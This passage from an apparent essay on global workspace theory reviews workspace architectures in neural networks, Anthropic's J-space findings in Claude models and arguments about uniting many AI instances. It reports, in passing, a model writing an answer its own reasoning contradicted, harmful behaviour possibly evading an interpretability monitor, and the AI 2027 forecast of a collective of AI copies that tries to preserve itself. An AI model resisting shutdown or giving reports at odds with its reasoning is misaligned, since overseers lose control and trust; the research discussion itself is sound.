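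The workspace also needs fewer comparisons than pairwise attention when there are many modules, much as a central selector needs fewer links. Pairwise attention takes *n*² comparisons for *n* modules, whereas a workspace with *m* slots takes *nm* to write and *nm* to read. One task used images of 256 patches and a workspace of 8 slots, for which pairwise attention would take 65,536 comparisons and the workspace 4,096. Doubling the number of patches would quadruple the first figure and double the second.

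### Results against pairwise attention

In that task, the network had to decide whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle. Goyal and colleagues found that transformers with a workspace learned faster and became more accurate than those with pairwise attention. The same was true when the networks answered questions about images of six coloured shapes, such as which shape was closest to the red one. Only a few patches matter in either task, so a limit on what enters the workspace should help.

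The gains were much smaller on CATER, a set of videos in which objects move around a six-by-six grid and sometimes cover one another. The network had to predict which cell contained a target object at the end of each video. The table shows how often its top prediction was right, and how often the right cell was among its top five.

| Network | First choice right | Right cell in top five |
|---|---|---|
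| Pairwise attention | 70.8% | 87.8% |
| Pairwise attention, more weights | 70.2% | 88.3% |
| Set Transformer | 65.3% | 83.6% |
| Workspace, all modules write | 71.3% | 88.3% |
| Workspace, top five write | 71.1% | 88.6% |

The workspace beat ordinary pairwise attention by half a percentage point on first choices, about the size of the margins of error. The Set Transformer did worst, although it also passes information through a narrow intermediate layer. Unlike the workspace, that layer doesn't carry its contents from one stage to the next. A narrow channel alone is evidently not enough to improve performance.

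The workspace wasn't very narrow in this task either. The transformer received each video as ten pieces, and the workspace had eight slots. In a test of predicting the next word, the workspace had two slots of 1,024 numbers each, while the four modules that shared it had 1,024 numbers between them. This workspace did better than pairwise links, and did best when only two modules could write to it. But it had room for everything the modules contained, so it was a bottleneck only because of the limit on which modules could write to it.

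Networks with a workspace also did better on video games. Goyal and colleagues trained networks of ten modules on one Atari game and then on another, for 36 pairs of games. The typical network with a workspace scored 13 percent more on the first game and 11 percent more on the second than its counterpart with pairwise links.

Replacing pairwise attention with a workspace changes, among other things, which parts of the network are connected, how much information can pass between them and whether the network has a lasting memory. Goyal and colleagues tested some of these changes separately on the task with coloured shapes. When they erased the workspace after every stage, the network learned much more slowly, so part of the benefit came from memory. A transformer with two rounds of pairwise attention per stage instead of a workspace did worse than the network with only a workspace, and so did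 a network with both a workspace and pairwise attention.

The last result is the most relevant to premise 4, because performance fell even though the additional links should have increased the bandwidth. But it comes from one small task and concerns only how well the network learned to answer questions.

### The best number of slots

Goyal and colleagues varied the number of workspace slots in a network that predicted the movements of bouncing balls. If a narrow stage were what mattered, the network with the fewest slots should have done best. They measured the error in the network's predictions and how cleanly it assigned different balls to different modules, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

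| Communication | Separation of balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| Workspace, 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| Workspace, 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| Workspace, 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| Workspace, 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| Workspace, 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

With two slots, the workspace did worse than pairwise links on both measures. It did best with five, and with ten it was only slightly better than pairwise links. Goyal and colleagues reasonably present the drop at ten slots as support for limited bandwidth, but the poor result at two slots is just as clear. The best capacity probably depends on how many things the network must track for the task. These results fit Baars's estimate of one to four items on the stage better than Dehaene's single content, though networks this small are weak evidence about brains.

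Other comparisons of a shared hub with all-to-all links have had mixed results. Some networks process graphs, or sets of points joined by lines, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Engineers can add one extra point linked to all the others, or let every point attend to every other point. *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (2025) cites a study in which neither design consistently beat the other. But in *MANAR*, Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026) replaced standard attention with a workspace-style bottleneck, and their network matched or exceeded the usual designs on language, vision and speech, so the successes extend beyond toy problems.

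### A workspace agent that moves and one that adds

In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2024) put a workspace in an agent that moved through realistic 3D scans of buildings. The agent heard a sound, such as a dripping sink, for a limited time and had to find the source. One module processed sight and another processed sound. An attention mechanism chose what entered a shared working memory, which the agent broadcast back to both modules.

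The workspace agent reached the target about 80 percent of the time at nearly every size of working memory. A similar agent without the attention mechanism or the broadcast did worse when the memory was small but about as well when it was larger. The workspace agent kept shifting its attention between sight and sound when its memory was small, but its attention hardly changed after the start when the memory was large.

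These results suggest that selection is useful when capacity is scarce, an idea close to Broadbent's view of attention. They provide less evidence about all-to-all links, because the comparison agent did not have them. Dossa and colleagues also removed attention and broadcast together, so the experiment can't show which one helped.

Chaining steps is closer to carrying out a plan. In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) built a network that adds by counting. To add 3 to 2, it loads the 2 into the workspace, passes it three times through a module that adds one, and then sends the 5 to an output module. A separate *router* learns which module to connect to the workspace at each step.

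The network got every sum right when it received the digits as simple codes, and 90 percent right when one of them was a handwritten image. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen then withheld some numbers during training. Their network outperformed a standard transformer and a standard recurrent network in all but one of the tests on these numbers, despite having fewer weights. It took longer to add larger numbers, as a system that counts should, while the other two mostly went straight to an answer.

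The workspace network had a large advantage in the comparison because its designers had hand-built the module that adds one, while the transformer had to learn that addition can be done by counting. The router also set the order of the steps, and it read the number to add directly, not from the workspace. The network carries out one step at a time because something outside the shared stage selects the steps, as the scheduler does in Hearsay-II.

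### Testing whether modules use the broadcast

A network can have a workspace and still find correct answers without using it. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) addressed this problem with a small language model called AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace). Two of its four modules can look up facts. One reads only records of who holds each object, and the other reads only records of where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine a fact from each, and the workspace is the only route between the modules.

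The modules exchange information in four rounds. In each round, every module writes a packet of numbers, and the packets compete with one another and with an empty option. The workspace then broadcasts a weighted mixture of the packets, which can affect what each module looks up next.

He and Wu first switched off the broadcast. The four main models had answered 98 percent of the questions that need both kinds of fact. Without the broadcast, their accuracy on those questions fell by 69 to 78 percentage points, but they could still answer nearly all the questions that need only one kind. The models therefore depend on the workspace to answer them when both kinds are needed, but this test doesn't show what the modules send through it. The first module might send the name of the person holding the football, which the second then looks up. Or it might somehow send the finished answer, which the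 second only passes on.

To distinguish these cases, He and Wu ran the model on one story but replaced the first module's packet with the one that module had produced for another story. In the first story, Bill is in the hospital, and Jeff is in the room with the football. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

| If the second module | The model answers |
|---|---|
| ignores the packet | room |
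| passes on an answer from the packet | kitchen |
| looks up the person named in the packet | hospital |

"Hospital" is wrong for both stories, and the model should give it only if it combines the new packet with the second module's own records. It gave this third kind of answer in 97 percent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 percent when He and Wu did not change the packet.

They also found that the packet affected the answer by changing which record the second module looked up. When they left the swapped packet in place but restored the second module's original lookup request, the original answer came back in all but one of the 2,048 cases. When they kept the original broadcast and changed only the lookup request, they got the answer that the swapped packet had produced, again in all but one.

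This is strong evidence that a broadcast can make separately held knowledge work together, but weaker evidence that competition for the stage is necessary. He and Wu trained other versions in which every packet always had the same weight, and these were about as accurate and combined facts in the same way. Versions in which modules sent messages directly to one another, with no common broadcast, also usually combined facts. Sharing information was therefore enough for this task, even without selecting among packets.

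### Networks that bypass their broadcast

He and Wu then built a model with two of AFGW's restrictions removed. One module could read all the records, and the output stage could read the workspace directly. This model still had specialised modules, a competition for limited space and a broadcast to every module, and both trained copies answered every test question correctly. But none of the 2,048 answers changed when He and Wu switched off the broadcast, or when they replaced it with the broadcast from a different question.

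The single reader had chained the two lookups by itself. Many answers went wrong when the output stage could no longer read the workspace, so the model did use it, but to hold results for the output stage and not to coordinate the modules. Someone who looked only at a diagram of the model and its test scores would have concluded that a global workspace was coordinating them.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found a similar bypass in a network with all-to-all attention. The network learned to copy information from one piece of the input to all the others by directing almost all its attention to that piece, so a broadcast hub formed within the dense links. The researchers then added a separate pathway for broadcasting. The network kept using the old hub, which still drew 91 percent of the attention in one layer, until they penalised it for using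 the hub. The share then fell to 6 percent, and the network did the task about equally well through the new pathway.

The hub shows that a network with all-to-all links can learn to broadcast from a single source to all its other parts. Premise 4 is about whether dense links are enough without a stage that selects, so an experimenter would have to check that a densely connected network has not developed such a stage itself. The hubs that Fesser and colleagues found in large vision models seem to do less, because replacing a hub's content with content from another image usually made little difference.

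Networks don't always use an available route around the workspace. The path they use depends on their training as well as their wiring. In eight other AFGW models, He and Wu let one of the two modules read both sets of records, so it could have worked out the answer alone, but all eight still combined facts through the workspace. In another pair of models, a second route between the modules was unused when training began and stayed unused.

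Training can also change what a model broadcasts. He and Wu trained two models with identical designs, but made the second module's records unreliable while training one of them. That model learned to send the finished answer through the workspace, while the other learned to send what the second module needed to do its own lookup. Both were almost perfectly accurate, but failed when He and Wu switched off the workspace.

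Switching off a channel can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a channel that a model uses look nearly useless. He and Wu trained two models to work with either the workspace or a second route, and then removed the workspace's content. One model lost 22 of 512 answers and the other lost 6. But when they swapped a packet with both routes open, 76 and 134 answers changed to the ones that a combination of facts predicts, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. This suggests that the models were using the workspace, even though they could do nearly as well without it.

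A claim that a broadcast unites a system therefore needs evidence of what the receivers do with it. Showing that a shared channel exists, or that the system fails without it, is not enough. The best test is to change the content of the broadcast and see whether each receiver changes its behaviour to match. The same standard applies to brains, where ignition experiments show that content spreads but seldom show what other areas do with it. It also applies to workspace-like patterns inside a language model, such as the J-space, and to a message board that many AI agents share. Agents that can all read a board may act in step because of the board or because they have the same training and instructions.

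### One objective for all the modules

In nearly all of these experiments, the network has one job, such as naming a cell in a grid or choosing the next turn. If two modules have incompatible information, the network gives a worse answer, but it can't pursue two plans at once because it has only one output. In this sense, the networks with pairwise links are as unified as those with a workspace. Higher accuracy shows that a network shares information better, but it doesn't show that a workspace made one agent out of several.

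AFGW's version with three receivers comes closest to a test of joint behaviour. One module stores who holds an object, and three others store each person's location, associated colour and access permissions. After He and Wu swapped a single packet, all three receivers gave answers that fit the new holder in 84 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent before the swap. One short message can evidently keep three modules consistent. But the modules were answering separate questions, so inconsistent answers would not have interfered with one another.

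Training is another source of unity. The modules and the channel between them are usually trained together to reduce a single measure of error, which gives them a common code and a common standard of success. Shanahan thought that a body supplies this kind of standard and that a village with a radio station lacks it. Thousands of instances of one language model start with the same weights, so they may share much of the code, but they may not have learned what to send one another or when to give up their own plan for another's. A workspace that works well among modules trained together could therefore fail among instances that have never had to cooperate.

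## Workspace-like structure inside a single language model

Engineers don't build a workspace into today's large language models. Most of these models are transformers with ordinary attention, so each piece of text can take information directly from every earlier piece. But in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something like a workspace had formed in the company's Claude models during training. They call it the J-space. They did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on a smaller and a larger model.

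Any test of premise 4 must account for shared stages that form in this way. Because of the finding, researchers can also look inside one instance to see how narrow that stage is and whether it converges on one plan.

### The Jacobian lens

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector, and each layer in turn reads this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to pick the next token. The numbers in the middle layers have no labels, so researchers need a way to work out what they represent.

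Gurnee and colleagues started from the fact that people can usually put their conscious thoughts into words. They looked for activity in the middle layers that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, takes its name from the Jacobian, a grid of numbers that records how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer *l*, they calculated:

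*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation vector in layer *l* at position *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the vector in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 stretches of text.

Averaging separates an activity pattern's general effect from its effect in one particular text. Suppose strengthening a pattern raises the score for "spider" by 4 in a passage about webs and by 2 and 3 in two unrelated passages. The average is 3, so the lens links the pattern to "spider". If strengthening the pattern raises the score by 4 in the first passage but lowers it by 2 in each of the others, the average is 0 and the lens does not link them.

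To read an activation vector *h* in layer *l*, the researchers then calculated:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

Multiplying by *J*ₗ translates the vector into the form the last layer uses, and "norm" rescales it. *W*, the model's own grid of weights, turns the rescaled vector into word scores, and softmax again turns the scores into shares. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. When Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in its middle layers included "spider", a word that appears neither in the question nor in the answer, "8".

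Each token in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction in each layer, called its *J-lens vector*. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation vector has numbers, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues keep the J-space from including every activation by allowing only mixtures of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative amounts. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such mixture, and the rest lies outside the J-space.

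### Swapping the contents

A list of words could reflect a decision that the model makes elsewhere, so the researchers changed the contents to see whether the model's behavior would change. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measured how much of each word's J-lens vector the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 and 5, with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6" instead of "8". In 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

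The J-space part of an activation is small, but it has most of the effect on the answer. In a set of 90 such questions, the researchers built a pattern for each hidden concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the outside part. When they swapped the outside part but kept the concept's J-space contents fixed, the rate fell from 28 to 6 percent, so most of the outside part's influence had passed through the J-space.

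One swap can also change the answers to several kinds of question. After the researchers exchanged "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the answers changed together because the model uses one shared pattern for the country rather than a different one for each type of question. This comes close to the best test of a broadcast, which is to change its content and see whether each receiver responds accordingly. But swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials overall, including 42 of 48 with countries and none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have found the wrong directions for them.

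Other tasks don't use the J-space even when it contains the relevant word. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
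| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently accesses the same fact in two ways. It uses the J-space to name or reason about a text's language, but not to keep writing in that language. Similarly, people can steer a car or keep their balance without using the workspace.

Two of the experiments are about plans. When Sonnet 4.5 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "night", its J-space contained "fight" before it began the second line, which ended "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the J-space changed the ending to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. In the other experiment, the model had to repeat its last choice or switch, depending on whether that choice had made it "happy" or "sad". The prompt mentioned both strategies,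 but only the appropriate one was strongly present in the J-space, and swapping the two reversed the model's choice.

These experiments give good evidence that the J-space can carry a selected plan to the processes that execute it, but they don't show that the J-space selects the plan. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space.

### Removing the contents

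The researchers also tried to suppress the whole J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still classified the mood of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. It also became worse at translating, summarizing and writing sonnets than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space was intact.

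A narrower removal made the model worse at holding an answer back. The researchers gave it sentences that hint at a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country suggested or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space's layers hardly affected its ability to name the country. But when it was supposed to name a different one, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often as before. The model seems to need the word in its J-space to avoid saying it. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing a habitual response.

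### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimated the J-space's capacity in several ways. They first counted how many J-lens vectors help reconstruct an activation more than random directions do, and typically found about 25. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

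Twenty-five active vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several words can describe one idea. To count ideas, the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words and checked after each word which list words ranked in the lens's top 25. With unrelated words, about six of those already read were present somewhere in the J-space's layers, but only one or two at any single layer. The count stayed flat as the model read on, because older words dropped out.

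Lists from one category behaved differently. A few animal names were enough to bring in nearly all 80 animals on the list, including those the model had not yet read. The model was probably representing the category "animals" through many related words rather than remembering 80 items. When the list changed to colours, the colours quickly replaced the animals.

The figure of one or two fits the idea of a narrow stage, but it applies to one layer at one position. A model keeps a separate activation vector for every token and processes many prompt positions in parallel. The J-space is more like a row of small stages than a single one. Each stage can hold different contents, and later positions can use information from all earlier ones.

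### Commitment, broadcast and interference

To test for something like ignition, the researchers made ambiguous words by blending the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. They put these blends into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them at a certain proportion.

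With the most evenly balanced blends, the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest, and rarely stayed in between. Sergent and colleagues found a similar split in people's brain responses to faint sounds. The rest of the model's activation also became sharp, though slightly later than the J-space part, so settling on one country may be a general property of the middle layers. The model was also choosing between two readings of one word, so the experiment doesn't show how it would choose between two clear plans.

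Information can spread from the J-space to later layers at the same position and to later positions in the text. Within a position, the blocks that process each token separately amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Between positions, a small set of *attention heads*, the components that copy information from one token to another, carried J-space content especially well.

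When the researchers switched off the top 1 percent of these heads, the contents of the J-space changed more than when they switched off as many random heads. The model's choice of next word changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. But the model became much worse at reporting concepts inserted into the J-space. In an earlier test, the researchers had inserted a concept such as "lightning" while the model read a question, and asked what it noticed. It reported the concept 54 percent of the time with all its heads working and 9 percent of the time with the top 1 percent switched off. This is much stronger evidence of a broadcast than a wiring diagram would be, because it shows that a later process depends on receiving the content.

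The last of these tests gave the model two silent tasks while it copied out an unrelated sentence. When the tasks were to think about citrus fruits and about farm animals, words for both often appeared at the same position in the J-space, at about the rate expected by chance. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 instead of thinking about farm animals, content from the two tasks rarely appeared together. At positions where one task's content was present, the other's was present 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. The answer, 7, reached the top five words somewhere in the sentence in 95 percent of trials when arithmetic was the only silent task, and in 72 percent when the model had both tasks.

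The model can apparently hold two simple ideas at once, but a calculation tends to displace other contents. This resembles the queue in human dual-task experiments, except that the model spreads the tasks over different words instead of responding late. The interference was modest, and both tasks were compatible parts of one instruction, so the result is evidence of limited capacity rather than of one plan suppressing another.

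### How closely the J-space resembles the brain's workspace

In their commentary on these experiments, Dehaene and Naccache see a close functional match between the J-space and a workspace. The J-space is available for report, has limited capacity, reaches many other processes and supports deliberate reasoning, while routine processing goes on outside it. They find it especially valuable that the J-space emerged in training, because this suggests that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible thinking.

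Dehaene and Naccache also point to differences between the brain and the model. In the brain, loops between distant areas keep information active, but a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. They think the series of layers and the repeated production of tokens may partly make up for the lack of loops. The neuronal theory also predicts specialised workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of patterns across the same units that handle everything else.

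At first, they thought 25 active words seemed too many for a human-like bottleneck. They suggested that the words might describe different sides of a single "state of mind", and later tests with word lists tend to support this. They also asked for tests of ignition and of competition between tasks, and Anthropic added the experiments with blended countries and silent arithmetic after the commentary's first draft. They are still unsure whether the limits are like those of the human workspace. Their commentary isn't an independent check, since it grew out of exchanges with Anthropic, and Dehaene used Claude to help with the first draft.

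Working outside Anthropic, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the lens to image-and-text models from several developers in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. They found that the question given to a model affects which concepts they can read from its internal states, and that altering those concepts can change its answers. These patterns appeared across model families, although the models' internal organisation differed. This makes it less likely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude. But Huang and Wang used a version of the same lens, so their work shares some of its assumptions, and they mainly studied which concepts a model can use, not whether plans compete.

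The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on AI models, shows up as two separate words. A more serious problem for anyone looking for plans is that the lens doesn't show how the items it lists are related. If it shows "Alice", "Bob" and "pay", an observer can't tell who should pay whom. Gurnee and colleagues developed extensions that recover some longer phrases, but they also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

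The J-space also exists before a model has anything like a consistent point of view. Developers first train a language model to predict all kinds of text, then train it to act as an assistant. In one experiment, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller and said that the pain had gone. As the assistant model read this, its J-space contained "unsafe" and "dangerous". At the same point in the text, the J-space of the model before assistant training contained "pain" and "feels". A workspace can therefore help a model write any character's words, and further training seems to give the workspace one character's concerns. This fits the earlier point that a selector needs a standard from somewhere else.

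### The output token as a second serial stage

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, chooses one, and adds it to the text that all later steps can use. The output token therefore matches a stage that takes one item at a time better than the J-space does. Its selection rule is also known. The model usually chooses either the highest-scoring token or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen.

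The stage is also extremely narrow. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Both figures are upper limits, because text is predictable and many of the bits in an activation make little difference.

Attention lets later positions in a language model read stored activations from earlier ones. If everything had to pass through the output token instead, the model would lose nearly all its internal work after each word. Gurnee and colleagues describe the token as a significant limit on bandwidth, but note that the model can still retrieve any earlier internal state that it computed in an earlier layer. Suppose the model works out "spider" in layer 50 while reading one word. At the next word, layers 51 and above can use that result directly, but layer 10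 can't. A result from the top of the network can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it again.

This limits how many steps a model can take without writing them down. When Opus 4.5, the larger model, calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. A long enough calculation would need more layers than the model has. If the model writes down each step, it can start the next one from the first layer. This probably explains why suppressing the J-space reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance on maths problems much less when it could write out its working.

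The large difference in bits can also mislead. An instance computes its stored activations from its text, so a second instance with the same weights and full text could recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. Storing the activations saves computation but adds no information beyond what the text and weights determine. A short message between instances restricts the information shared more if the receiver hasn't read the rest of the sender's text.

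Writing one token at a time doesn't guarantee that a model follows one plan. Gurnee and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, a later model, worked on a geometry problem whose answer was 24. It repeatedly derived 24 but kept writing 48, wrote complaints about this in its reasoning, and finally answered 48. Like the robot that did a bit of one response and then a bit of another, it produced output serially without a stable commitment.

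What a model has already written can also override what is in its J-space. In another experiment, the researchers found questions on which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in its J-space, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for that option. This counts against the idea that whatever enters the workspace controls what the system does next.

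A single instance usually has only one stream of output, much as a person has one body. It can't write two different words in the same place, whatever is happening inside it. Its unity of action could therefore come from the J-space, the output token, training or some combination, and these experiments don't separate their contributions.

### Workspaces in language agents

Engineers can also build a workspace around a language model. A *language agent* is a program that gives a model a memory, plans and a way to act, usually by storing text and feeding selected parts back to the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, argue that such an agent could easily meet the conditions for consciousness if global workspace theory is correct. They set four conditions:

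1. The system has modules that work in parallel.
2. The modules' contents compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules and the workspace influence which ones win.
3. The workspace maintains and processes these contents, partly to make them more coherent.
4. It broadcasts the results to enough of the modules.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent stored its observations, beliefs and plans in one long text file, and a retrieval function picked the entries that seemed most important, recent and relevant. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these agents fall short because everything enters the file without competition and the agents have no clearly separate modules.

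Their modified agent has separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. At regular intervals, a competition function picks 50 items to enter a central workspace. Ten are the most noticeable observations, and the other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency. The workspace then forms a plan, chooses an action and sends the results back to the belief and plan modules.

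Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that the workspace itself must be small. They imagine a person whose working memory expands from seven items to ten thousand, and argue that this person would be conscious of more rather than lose consciousness. Their argument is about experience, not unity of action. A workspace with ten thousand items could contain many incompatible plans. In their design, the workspace makes the agent's plans coherent and chooses one action, so the agent's unity would depend more on how the workspace resolves conflicts than on how little it holds. This is an alternative to premise 3, but they don't test whether the design works.

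The design also shows how a workspace could extend beyond one instance. Each of the three modules could be a separate instance of the same model, connected to the others only by the text that the competition function selects. Each instance would still have its own J-space, but the shared workspace would be in the surrounding program. Whether the modules acted as one agent would depend on whether each followed the plan it received.

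### Separate contents in each instance

Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude has no hemispheres, but wonder whether a suitably divided model could host two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, as the two halves of a split brain may. Running two instances of the same model produces something similar without dividing it. Both instances have the same J-lens vectors, because these depend on the weights, but the contents of each J-space depend on that instance's context. If one instance is given a Spanish passage and the other a French one, "Spanish" can be active in the first and "French" in the second.

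All the J-space experiments measured the effects of a change within a single run of a model. If researchers swap "fight" for "light" in one instance, a second instance will be affected only if something passes the change on, such as the finished line of verse. To show that a workspace spans several instances, researchers would have to change a plan in one instance and find that the others drop their own plans and follow it. None of the experiments tested this, so they give no evidence of such a workspace.

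## Arguments about what would unite many AI instances

Years before anyone ran thousands of copies of a language model, writers on the future of AI asked what could turn many minds into one. Several answered roughly that minds merge when they exchange enough information, which contradicts premise 4, but most of these writers also relied on something besides bandwidth.

### The case for bandwidth

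In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes collective superintelligence as a large group of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind. He asks whether the internet could become more than the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and house an "emerging unified super-intellect" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*). On this view, a collective could become one intellect as it becomes more integrated.

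"Integration" could mean bandwidth, topology or a selection rule. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, a collective can improve by gaining members or by organising them better. Better organisation is a matter of architecture, so Bostrom doesn't clearly favour bandwidth.

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose joining two brains with artificial links. They estimate that this would take "probably at least millions" of links, because the corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres. One implant they cite had 96 electrodes, but they regard closing that gap as a matter of scaling up.

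Sotala and Valpola want so many links because they think, much as Duncan, Humphreys and Ward did, that brain areas converge on one object through linked competitions. Two joined brains would attend to the same thing if each could influence which object wins the other's competition. Both would also have to learn what the other's signals mean, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days and more likely months or years. The dense links therefore carry data and also form a selection rule without a centre.

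Sotala and Valpola argued in 2012 that cutting the corpus callosum makes two minds, so joining two brains should make one. This analogy is weaker than it looked then, because most patients with a complete cut still act as one person in daily life. Sotala and Valpola, who take bandwidth seriously, also describe a design in which joined minds share all their memories but keep several trains of thought, because the hardware stops these from interfering with one another. Such a system would have very high bandwidth but no single focus.

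In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) points out that thousands of copies of one model can each train on different data and then average what they have learned. Brains can't do this, and people pass on knowledge by teaching, which is slow. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.50, and training moves it to 0.54 in one copy and 0.49 in another. Both copies adopt the average, 0.515, so each learns something from data it never saw.

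In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton calls such copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In CEOInterviews' excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits. A person speaking at an estimated 39 bits per second would have to talk nonstop for about 800 years to convey that much.

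This is a strong argument about learning, but it has little bearing on plans. Two copies that averaged their weights overnight can still book the same meeting room for different meetings in the morning. Averaging may indirectly help unify them, because it keeps them alike, and similar copies may make the same choices.

Of these arguments, AI 2027, a forecast from April 2025 written as a story, comes closest to describing a single agent. In the story, a company lets its AI pass internal vectors back to its own early layers instead of writing out its reasoning. Each vector could carry over 1,000 times as much information as a token. Copies of the AI also share memory banks made of these vectors. By late 2027, 400,000 copies with a global memory bank work together as a "near-perfect hive mind".

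AI 2027 changes more than the bandwidth between copies. The company also trains a thousand copies at a time on joint projects and scores the result, and the copies organise themselves into a corporation-like structure with subdivisions and managers. Either change could unite them without a wider channel. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, yet the collective tries to preserve itself. AI 2027 attributes this contrast to routine shutdowns during research and to the pressures that make human organisations protect themselves, neither of which depends on bandwidth.

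People already form group agents using no channel richer than speech. Danaher and Petersen (*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*) give the example of intimate partners, who can share goals and intentions for long periods and whose occasional conflicts don't end the partnership. They add that unity in large groups, such as nations, is often tenuous and temporary, and that technology might make it last. A defender of bandwidth could therefore say that speech is enough for a couple but large groups need more bandwidth. A defender of architecture would answer that large groups need better ways to decide. The example can't settle which of them is right.

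### Ten instances and one bit

A simple calculation supports the argument for architecture. Suppose ten instances have to rename a company's files. They could put either the date or the client's name first. Both schemes are equally good, but a mixture would make the files hard to find. The instances share all their data, including both schemes, but nothing in it favours either one, so each instance picks at random.

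Each of the other nine instances has a one-in-two chance of matching the first, so the probability that all ten agree is (1/2)⁹, or 1/512. More data about the files won't raise that probability. But if a selector tosses a coin and broadcasts one bit, 0 for the date and 1 for the name, the instances will agree every time, provided they obey it.

The advantage grows with the number of instances and plans. If *n* instances each choose among *k* equally good plans, they all agree by chance with probability 1/*k*ⁿ⁻¹, but naming the chosen plan takes only log₂ *k* bits, however many instances there are. With four plans, ten instances would agree by chance once in 262,144 attempts, and the selector would need two bits to name the plan.

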